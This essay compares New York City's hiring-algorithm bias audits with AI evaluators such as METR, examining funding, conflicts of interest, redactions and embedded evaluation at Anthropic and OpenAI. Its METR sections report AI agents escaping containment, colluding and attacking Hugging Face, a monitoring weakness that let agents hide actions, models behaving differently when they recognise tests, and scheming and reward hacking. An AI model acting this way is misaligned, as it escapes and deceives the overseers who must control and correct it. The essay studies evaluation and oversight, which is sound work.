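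The department also issued a policy statement in the autumn warning companies about algorithms that harm workers or consumers. WilmerHale reports a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, but that was for breaking the city's delivery-worker law. The settlement shows that the department can punish a large company, but not that employers now face a serious risk of fines over hiring audits. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144.

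Job applicants may eventually be able to enforce some rules themselves. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) describes a bill, announced in October, that would let individuals, workers and non-profit groups sue over unfair, deceptive or otherwise unlawful practices. The bill was still pending in late November, and it is unclear whether it would allow lawsuits over missing bias audits.

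In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group whether or not anyone intended it. In December 2025 New York State wrote disparate impact into its human rights law, though its courts had largely accepted such claims already. A bad ratio in an audit is therefore less likely to bring a federal investigation but may be more useful in a state case. This gives employers more reason to fix their tools and to keep the figures private.

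### The case for a narrow test

Wright and colleagues criticize the law but defend it as a first step. Employers that must commission an audit have to find out which tools they use, record the results and discuss whether they need the software. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That reduces bias from algorithms, but nobody knows whether the people who replaced the software are fairer. The law doesn't require employers to measure bias in human decisions, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 can't tell whether a human reviewer would do better or worse.

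Another advantage of a narrow test is that other people can check it. Because the law fixes what an audit must contain, the Comptroller's staff could review the same audits as the city and show how much the city had missed, and Gerchick and colleagues could compare 116 audits and work out what the missing data might conceal.

Auditors applied even this simple formula differently, because they disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list impact ratios and data reliability among the areas that need attention. Both work for Eticas, which sells software for these audits, so they have a commercial interest in the subject but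 also practical experience of it.

Published audits can also disappear, because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues had to save their own copies, and they recommend that employers file every audit with the regulator in a standard format. Wright and colleagues would also apply the law to any tool that ranks or scores applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it. With both changes, a missing audit would be much stronger evidence that an employer had broken the law.

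Wright and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. This would create a duty to fix the worst tools, but it would also give auditors and their clients a number to aim for, as the pollution limit did in Gujarat. New York would probably need backchecks of the applicant records behind each ratio, because recalculating the ratio from the published totals cannot reveal records that an employer left out.

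## METR: an evaluator that takes no fee from the companies it assesses

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies the most advanced AI systems to find out whether their developers could lose control of them. It charges the developers nothing, so an unfavourable report costs it no fees. It therefore has no paying client like an employer in New York, who can pay for an audit of its hiring software and keep the result private if it dislikes it. But METR can assess an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access, and developers still restrict what it may publish.

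### Donors instead of clients

Donations pay for most of METR's work. METR's named donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organiser), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office with the technical side of assessing loss-of-control risks. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones.

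The ban on employees' donations is stricter than METR's earlier policy. In a previous fundraising appeal, METR was open to gifts from employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Employees often own shares in their company, so the old rule could have left METR dependent on people who would lose money from a damaging report.

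METR's budget has grown quickly. CNBC (2026) reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to its tax filing, and that in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because commitments are promises of future funding and may cover several years.

If a developer stops cooperating, METR can use this money to keep all its staff and move researchers to work that doesn't need a developer's involvement, such as its randomised trial of how AI tools affected experienced programmers.

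Donors can also influence an evaluator, though less directly than clients. METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes, so its researchers study loss of control rather than, for example, lonely users' dependence on chatbots. Alarming results might also help it raise money. Its 2026 work shows little sign of a bias toward alarming results. In June, METR concluded that a new OpenAI model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, and in November it gave very little weight to the most dramatic figure Anthropic's staff offered.

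Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as they do in established industries. Philanthropy may also be too small to fund this work. Tech Policy Press calls it unpredictable and insufficient.

### What donations cannot buy

By late September 2026, METR's *Featured Research* listed 22 assessments of models, incidents and companies' own risk reports. METR carried out 19 of them in partnership with the company concerned. The three without company involvement examined the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

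All 19 partnerships involved OpenAI, Anthropic or both. OpenAI featured in 12 of the 22 assessments, so METR would have lost more than half of this work without OpenAI's cooperation. METR therefore lacks the protection that DeAngelo thought auditors gain from having many clients. It has no fees to lose, but it could lose future access after an unfavourable report.

AI companies also give METR large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models. The tokens have a cash value, and METR could replace some of them by paying for public models like any other customer. But it could not buy access to an unreleased model if the company that owns it refused.

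An evaluator also needs people who understand how companies build AI systems, and most of those people work for the companies. METR says it competes with AI developers for staff and that the developers' rising pay makes it harder to recruit. Its researchers may therefore have worked for a company they assess, or hope to work for one.

Secrecy is another condition of access. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR itself. It applies them to AI companies' secrets and to information about its own funding and its relationships with those companies. Outsiders may therefore see only part of what METR has agreed with a developer.

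METR's early work shows that an unpaid evaluator may be able to do little. In 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later asked people not to describe this work as auditing. Its researchers had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what they found and no formal expectation that the results would affect a release. They also never had access to the final version of GPT-4. METR has since won better terms, but they vary considerably between assessments.

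### Checking what developers claim

METR sometimes reviews a company's argument that its systems are safe and judges whether the evidence supports it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems automating research. It said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

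Anthropic's report also drew on unpublished evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work with the company. METR tried to mark where this evidence had influenced its review, but did not consider whether Anthropic should have published the evidence.

Later that month METR published its Frontier Risk Report, with participation from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Why donate?* describes it as a pilot assessment of "rogue deployment", which broadly means AI agents operating inside a company without its permission or control. METR (2025) had planned such assessments, which would examine whole companies instead of single models and combine the results into a public industry report. Covering several companies could reduce METR's dependence on any one of them, because a company that refused would stand out. But METR planned to ask the companies for information and had no power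 to demand it.

In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it. METR's usual measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. METR had flagged the model's behaviour in some of the attempts, and the result depended heavily on how it scored them. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives three estimates:

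| Treatment of the flagged attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours |

Even the first estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR published all three estimates and considered none robust. A client who had paid for a number would probably have been unhappy with that, and an evaluator worried about repeat business might have chosen one estimate and defended it. METR also judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, but it based that judgment on other test results from OpenAI.

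### Six days investigating the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their containment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to help establish what happened. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* identifies the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI. They worked on site at OpenAI for six days in total, and METR took no payment from the company.

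METR published the results on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. noze notes that every earlier account of the incident had come from one of the parties involved.

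Six days was short for that much material, since reading it all on site would have required each of the three investigators to get through nearly 4,000 messages and files a day. They must have relied on searches, samples or software. Hugging Face had published its own technical timeline, so readers could partly check how the attack unfolded, but the investigators depended on OpenAI's records for the agents' reasoning. More money would not have solved either problem, though a longer visit would have helped with the volume of material.

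### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring system

METR and Redwood Research had already begun a different exercise inside OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation attacked the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. A Reuters report carried by CNA says the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI computers that never left the building.

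They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide many of their actions from monitoring. In March, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and also found several new vulnerabilities. In both cases, a very small team working for less than a month found faults in a safeguard the developer was already using. An evaluator who could only send prompts to a chatbot would have had little chance of finding them.

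OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, which METR and Redwood had agreed to in advance. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted. UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities* reports their explanation that the pilot was never intended to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

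There is good reason to keep much of the full report private, because a detailed account of how to evade a monitor would help people do it. Companies also worry that visiting evaluators could carry secrets to their rivals. Evaluators can also be attacked. METR disclosed in August that intruders had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

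But the evaluators could tell outsiders how serious the weaknesses were, how long they had existed and whether any agent had exploited them, without revealing how to repeat the attacks. Without an independent account of the redactions, readers of a short summary cannot tell whether the evaluators left out such facts because they were dangerous or because they were embarrassing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

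OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it had in use, but they did not verify the fixes. They also tested the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word that the faults are gone. The same two researchers could check this fairly easily by repeating their attacks on the repaired system and publishing how many still succeeded, without revealing their methods.

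### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most in-depth assessment of a company in 2026 examined whether AI was speeding up AI development. If it is, dangerous abilities could appear sooner than developers and governments expect. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff.

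METR estimated that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

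METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI (1 + 0.2 × 1). Staff estimated much larger gains for themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into the informal polls and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company equally.

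The benchmark index has weaknesses too. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. METR also warned that progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks.

Access improved the estimate, though perhaps only modestly. METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had previously published because it included unreleased models, but the gap is well within the margin of error. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the internal data more important. He argues that with only the released models, someone could still claim that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace.

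Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, to protect confidential details that might help other developers. METR disclosed this and acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret some of this evidence, so another expert might have reached a different estimate from the same data.

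Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drove the acceleration would show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about. He also said that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". His argument for withholding the evidence from the public is weaker when applied to a second evaluator bound to secrecy, who could examine the same material and publish only her own estimate.

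METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The comparison required access to both versions, and Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed the result.

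It is less clear whether the main finding, that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, hurt the company. The finding was awkward for its chief executive, who had just called for a slower pace. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, possibly in the largest offering ever, and investors may have liked the news. The assessment is therefore weaker evidence of METR's independence than it would be if the finding had clearly hurt Anthropic.

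Nobody had to act on the finding. Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling more capable models. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood against that policy. METR could state its view in public, but Anthropic still decided whether the threshold applied and what to do about it.

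### The AEF-1 standard

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* describes as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum. METR has included the checklist with its reports.

The standard runs to about 19 pages. Among its conditions on independence are the following:

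- The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
- The disclosures must include any ownership stake that the developer's competitors hold in the evaluator.
- The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or one of its direct competitors.

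The checklist turns such conditions into questions whose answers a reader can look up without knowing the evaluator. This makes reports easier to compare, but an evaluator can answer every question truthfully and still have a conflict that the checklist doesn't cover.

METR's refusal of fees goes beyond what the AI Evaluator Forum has asked of others. The forum's open letter about evaluators who work inside companies, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), opposes payment that depends on an evaluator's findings but does not oppose a flat fee.

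### Former employers, job offers and donors

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the forum's members are much less independent than they claim. He traces ties among the evaluators, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Several of these charities fund work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. This link between two evaluators does not show that a developer influenced METR, but it does suggest that a small circle of people has written the rules for judging its own independence.

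People involved with the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, and he then criticised the standard itself. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) observes that its employment question covers only staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". A person who left the company last month, or expects to join it next month, can truthfully answer no.

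He is right about that question. But the standard's general condition requires an evaluator to disclose any relevant conflict, and a recent job or a pending offer could easily count as one. The gap is therefore more in the checklist than in the general condition, but it still matters because people filling in a checklist tend to disclose only what it asks about.

Bak-Coleman reports that during METR's Anthropic assessment in the autumn, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. His source is the disclosure section of METR's own report, which suggests that METR revealed the talks even though the checklist did not ask about them, so readers could take them into account. The conflict remained, however, because an evaluator hoping for an offer has a reason to please the company even when the talks are public.

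The other example is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. According to Bak-Coleman, the report credits Cunningham under evaluations and infrastructure, but its AEF-1 checklist does not include his previous job. METR says that it reduces conflicts of interest where possible and discloses any that remain in its reports. It may have decided that his role created no conflict worth reporting, but disclosing his former employer would have let readers judge that.

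Evaluators need people who know how AI companies work, so a ban on former employees would be a poor solution. Other fields use milder rules. The scientific journal PNAS asks contributors to declare interests from the previous 48 months. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines can join a discussion of a product in which they have an interest, but cannot vote on recommendations about it. Under a similar rule, a staff member who was talking to Anthropic about a job could explain technical details to colleagues but not help decide the conclusions.

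Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues. In his invented example, a founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves to start an evaluation organisation, and then assesses her company. He says no specific question on the checklist would reveal this.

His criticism about money is that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR publishes the names of many donors, which helps, but readers can't tell from a name what shares the donor owns. Suppose a foundation gives an evaluator $5 million a year and holds $500 million of stock in a developer. If a damaging report lowered the share price by 2%, the foundation would lose $10 million, twice its annual gift. The bar on employees' donations would not prevent this conflict of interest. A donor with such a stake might never interfere, and might even want early warning of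 problems, but readers need to know about the stake to judge whether it matters.

The standard's rule on control has a similar gap, since it covers the developer under assessment but not its rivals, which could gain from a harsh report. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, an evaluator that OpenAI has since hired, though he notes that no public evidence shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

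These criticisms identify several ways a company or donor could influence METR, but they do not show that anyone changed a finding. METR has published conclusions that its partners probably disliked, and Bak-Coleman's description of the forum's evaluations as "clearly captured" goes further than his examples support. But when a company has redacted most of the best evidence, outsiders can't check the conclusions, so they have to judge METR partly by its interests.

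### The next invitation

Bak-Coleman's remaining objection is that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) similarly reports that evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on when they deal with much more powerful companies.

METR does not appear to have lost access so far because of unfavourable findings. It criticised Anthropic's risk report in May and began its deepest assessment of the company in August. It found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring over the summer. OpenAI still chose it in November as one of four outside assessors, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

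This record is encouraging, but it comes from an unusual year. After several incidents in which AI agents attacked real organisations, both companies were under pressure to show that outsiders could inspect their work, and dropping a well-known critic would have looked bad. They may be less patient when they face less scrutiny. The record also cannot show whether METR toned down a finding before publication or avoided questions it expected a company to resent.

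Because METR is funded by donations, a developer could more easily commit in advance to giving it several years of access, with no fee to negotiate and with the scope and publication terms fixed at the start. The developer would then have much less to withhold after a bad report. The agreement would also need to let METR say publicly if the developer ended that access early.

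## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as an employee. The evaluators would stay for weeks or months and use the developer's internal systems. Anthropic then hired the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly. OpenAI signed agreements with four much smaller organisations, at least two of which take no fee, but it restricted whom they could talk to and what they could publish.

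### Why testing a finished model can be too late

Outside evaluators have usually received a model at or near the end of its training. Some have had less than a week with it before release, and others more than 20 working days. At that stage they can observe what the model does in a test but not how it came to behave that way, and the developer may already have set a release date.

Models can also recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) warns of "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour, for instance by acting more safely. Suppose a model would sabotage 2% of real tasks, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 tests it would commit sabotage about once on average (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02), and the evaluator would have a 37% chance of seeing none. In 10,000 tests the evaluator would almost certainly see some, but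 would still estimate the rate at about 0.1% instead of 2%.

Apollo concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including the ability to examine a model's internal workings. It also wants third parties to assess training runs, not just the final checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). An evaluator who compares early and late checkpoints may see when a behaviour first appeared, and may learn from the training records whether the model earned high scores for it.

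Apollo Research accepts the objection that a developer understands its own training far better than any outside evaluator could, but argues that detecting scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend, takes expertise that developers don't need for building products. An outside organisation can gather that expertise and spread its cost over several developers. Apollo adds that this works only if such assessments become normal across the industry. Apollo would benefit from that norm, since it is one of the few organisations that could do the work, but the argument about shared costs is sound.

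Apollo also thinks outside evaluators can verify claims about training that a developer may be unable to prove without revealing commercial secrets. An evaluator can read the secret material and publish only the conclusion. Readers then have to trust the evaluator, as they did when Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence about the speed of its research.

### The September promises

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. In it he pledged to have independent observers evaluate the company's most powerful models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would give outsiders similar access. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed the idea but cautioned that a handful of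 organisations should not control oversight.

Altman promised "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). He made the promise when OpenAI was under pressure over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI made a second, weaker promise later that month. On 29 September, it and five other technology companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing the relevant clause as an agreement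 to "independent assessments of our safety controls". A one-week audit of documents chosen by the company would arguably meet that description, but it would give evaluators far less than employee-like access.

### The open letter's five conditions

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, published by the AI Evaluator Forum on 18 September, that set out what would make embedded evaluation credible. They asked for at least the following:

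- **Independence.** Developers should not own or govern the evaluator, or have other significant commercial business with it. No payment should depend on what the evaluator finds, and the evaluator should have full editorial control.
- **Several evaluators.** Developers should embed organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements, both with one another and with the company's staff.
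- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to publish their findings, evidence and terms of access. Developers could request redactions only for a limited time and for a short list of reasons, such as security and customers' privacy. Evaluators should also be able to speak freely to the company's board.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Developers should not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding after reaching one.
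- **Access.** Evaluators should be able to see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments can see, and to talk to relevant staff one to one.

The signatories included Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, both signing in a personal capacity. People who hope to be embedded have an interest in favourable terms, but they also know from experience which restrictions cause problems.

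These conditions concern finding harms and reporting them. None requires a company to delay a release or change a model after a bad finding.

### Accenture's work for Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on the day the letter appeared. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty will red-team models, test safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their developer intends. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. These investment figures do not show how much Accenture will be paid.

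Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to watch models during training, follow decisions about how it builds and releases them, talk to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. This work could begin to provide the outside assessment of safety culture that Brundage and colleagues found missing. But Anthropic acknowledged that it had not settled many details, including what information evaluators should see and how they should report.

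The Straits Times reports that Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because of the work's "importance and urgency", but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* adds that, until such funding exists, Anthropic plans to use different arrangements with different evaluators. It was discussing pilots in which METR and others would use their own money.

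Urgency is some reason for letting developers pay evaluators for now, since a government fund or an industry levy could take years to set up, and evaluators that rely on donations may be unable to hire enough people in the meantime. But a temporary arrangement can last, because a firm that builds a large business on developers' fees may not want a public body to take over the choice of evaluator, and the developers may grow used to choosing.

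Accenture's arrangement appears to fail the letter's test of independence because Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business that helps companies adopt Claude. Accenture therefore stands to gain from Claude's commercial success while looking for problems with it. If it wrote a harsh report, it could lose both the evaluation contract and some of its consulting income. The fee itself is not the problem, since the signatories objected only to payments that depend on the findings.

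DeAngelo's argument about large audit firms suggests that this may matter less than it seems. If Anthropic paid its entire $1 billion to Accenture in equal instalments of $200 million a year, each year's payment would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Losing that would barely affect Accenture as a whole. But Faculty, like the local offices that Reynolds and Francis studied, is only a small part of the firm, and its managers may care a great deal about keeping Anthropic as a client.

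Concern for its reputation could make Accenture either stricter or more lenient. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the agreement is not exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Accenture gains by being strict if those developers want reports that the public and regulators believe, but by being lenient if they mainly want a well-known name on a mild report. As long as developers choose the evaluator, their preferences matter more than the public's.

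On the other conditions, Anthropic's plans look better or are too vague to judge. It promised to bring in more evaluators and give them access "comparable to an employee's". That may still fall short of the letter's condition, because a junior employee sees much less than the senior staff who assess risk. Direct payment also leaves Accenture with no assurance of continued funding after an unflattering report. Anthropic said it would keep training and releasing models while the evaluators worked.

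Anthropic could help check whether payment affects evaluators' findings by giving the same questions to Faculty, which is paid, and METR, which funds its own work. It would keep them apart and let both publish their answers. One disagreement would prove little, since they have different skills. But if Faculty repeatedly judged Anthropic more favorably than METR did, that would be a good reason to bring forward the pooled fund. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to the Straits Times.

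### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the company's first four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. ITPro quotes OpenAI's statement that assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

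Apollo has the most detailed assignment. thezvi, who quotes the terms at length, reports that a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions, which it calls subversion, by testing four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
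3. Models have not attempted subversion when OpenAI used them internally.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

The third claim means little without the fourth, because OpenAI would probably have a clean record if it could not detect the attempts. The first claim is the hardest to test from outside, and Apollo's argument about training runs matters most for that claim. Apollo will examine training data, checkpoints and records of how OpenAI intervened during training, and will publish a separate report on training incentives.

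METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI also used this score-based training for the sycophantic update. METR can examine records of the model's attempts at tasks, test checkpoints and set its own priorities within the run. OpenAI and METR also made a preliminary agreement for another test of OpenAI's monitoring, but they haven't settled its scope.

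Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will review how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. They will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, many transcripts from earlier runs, and the raw text in which models reason before answering. Most safety reports give the result of a test without showing how many faults the test would have missed, and this review could help fill that gap.

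| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Undisclosed | METR, under its no-fee policy | Transluce, with OpenAI covering computing costs | Undisclosed |
| Duration | Four months | Undisclosed | Six weeks from early December | Undisclosed |
| Scope | Possible subversion by models, and OpenAI's ability to detect it | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Internal workings of models during training |
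| Access to staff | Approved employees, others on request | Undisclosed | Approved researchers | Undisclosed |
| What OpenAI may redact | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | One report, on released models only | Some findings as work proceeds |

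Who paid for Apollo's work is undisclosed, which matters because the work is expensive for an organisation of its size. The team of six is about a third of Apollo's estimated staff, and at an assumed $250,000 per person per year, four months of their work would cost $500,000. A flat fee from OpenAI would not by itself break the letter's conditions, but readers of Apollo's reports would still want to know who paid.

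If Apollo Research considers someone to have a financial interest in a company, it excludes them from evaluations of that company. This is stricter than only requiring disclosure. But the rule applies to individuals, so it cannot remove Apollo's own interest in being invited back.

### What the assessors may publish

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of any non-public information, a wider category than the letter allowed. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it discovered that such a model deceived its users, it could tell OpenAI but not the public. This undercuts a main reason for embedding evaluators, which was to learn about dangerous behaviour before a model is released.

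Some terms favour the evaluators. Transluce will send its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take complaints to the committee directly. It can also request more access during its work. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can likewise explain how redactions affected its findings. These November terms improve on those of the summer pilot at OpenAI, under which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions.

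Apollo also cannot publish what it learns by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for three days in October, for example, Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this formally or look for the gap in the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest and the logs are unavailable, Apollo cannot report what the engineer said, but it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions.

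OpenAI has sensible reasons for such a rule. Employees can misremember, repeat rumours or speak confidently about another team's work, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for its accuracy. The rule should do little harm when the facts also appear in code or logs, but could do more when they exist mainly in people's memories. For example, if a manager discouraged a test because the result might delay a release, there may be no record for Apollo to find, and OpenAI would have an obvious reason not to confirm the story.

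A refusal to attest is useful to readers only if they learn what it was about. A regulator or board member who read that OpenAI had declined to attest to a statement about its monitoring would know enough to ask questions. They would learn almost nothing from reading only that OpenAI had declined two attestations.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Boise State Public Radio reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who is not on the approved list therefore cannot raise a safety complaint privately with the evaluators. OpenAI told the station that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that they can use a separate process to obtain company statements about things they learn informally. The option to request interviews is less useful to assessors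 who do not yet know that there is a problem or whom to ask about it.

### Goodfire's ties to two developers

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Its researchers will use the company's software to watch training runs, investigate undesirable behaviour and improve alignment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

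Such work may still make models safer. Goodfire's findings will go straight to the people who can fix the problem, a connection that was missing in Bogen's accounts of ignored audits. But the public should not give the arrangement as much weight as an independent assessment, because a contractor hired to help a team has less reason to announce that the team has failed.

As Bak-Coleman pointed out, Goodfire also has investment from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. A small stake would not amount to ownership under the letter's first condition, but it gives Anthropic a financial interest in a company that works inside OpenAI.

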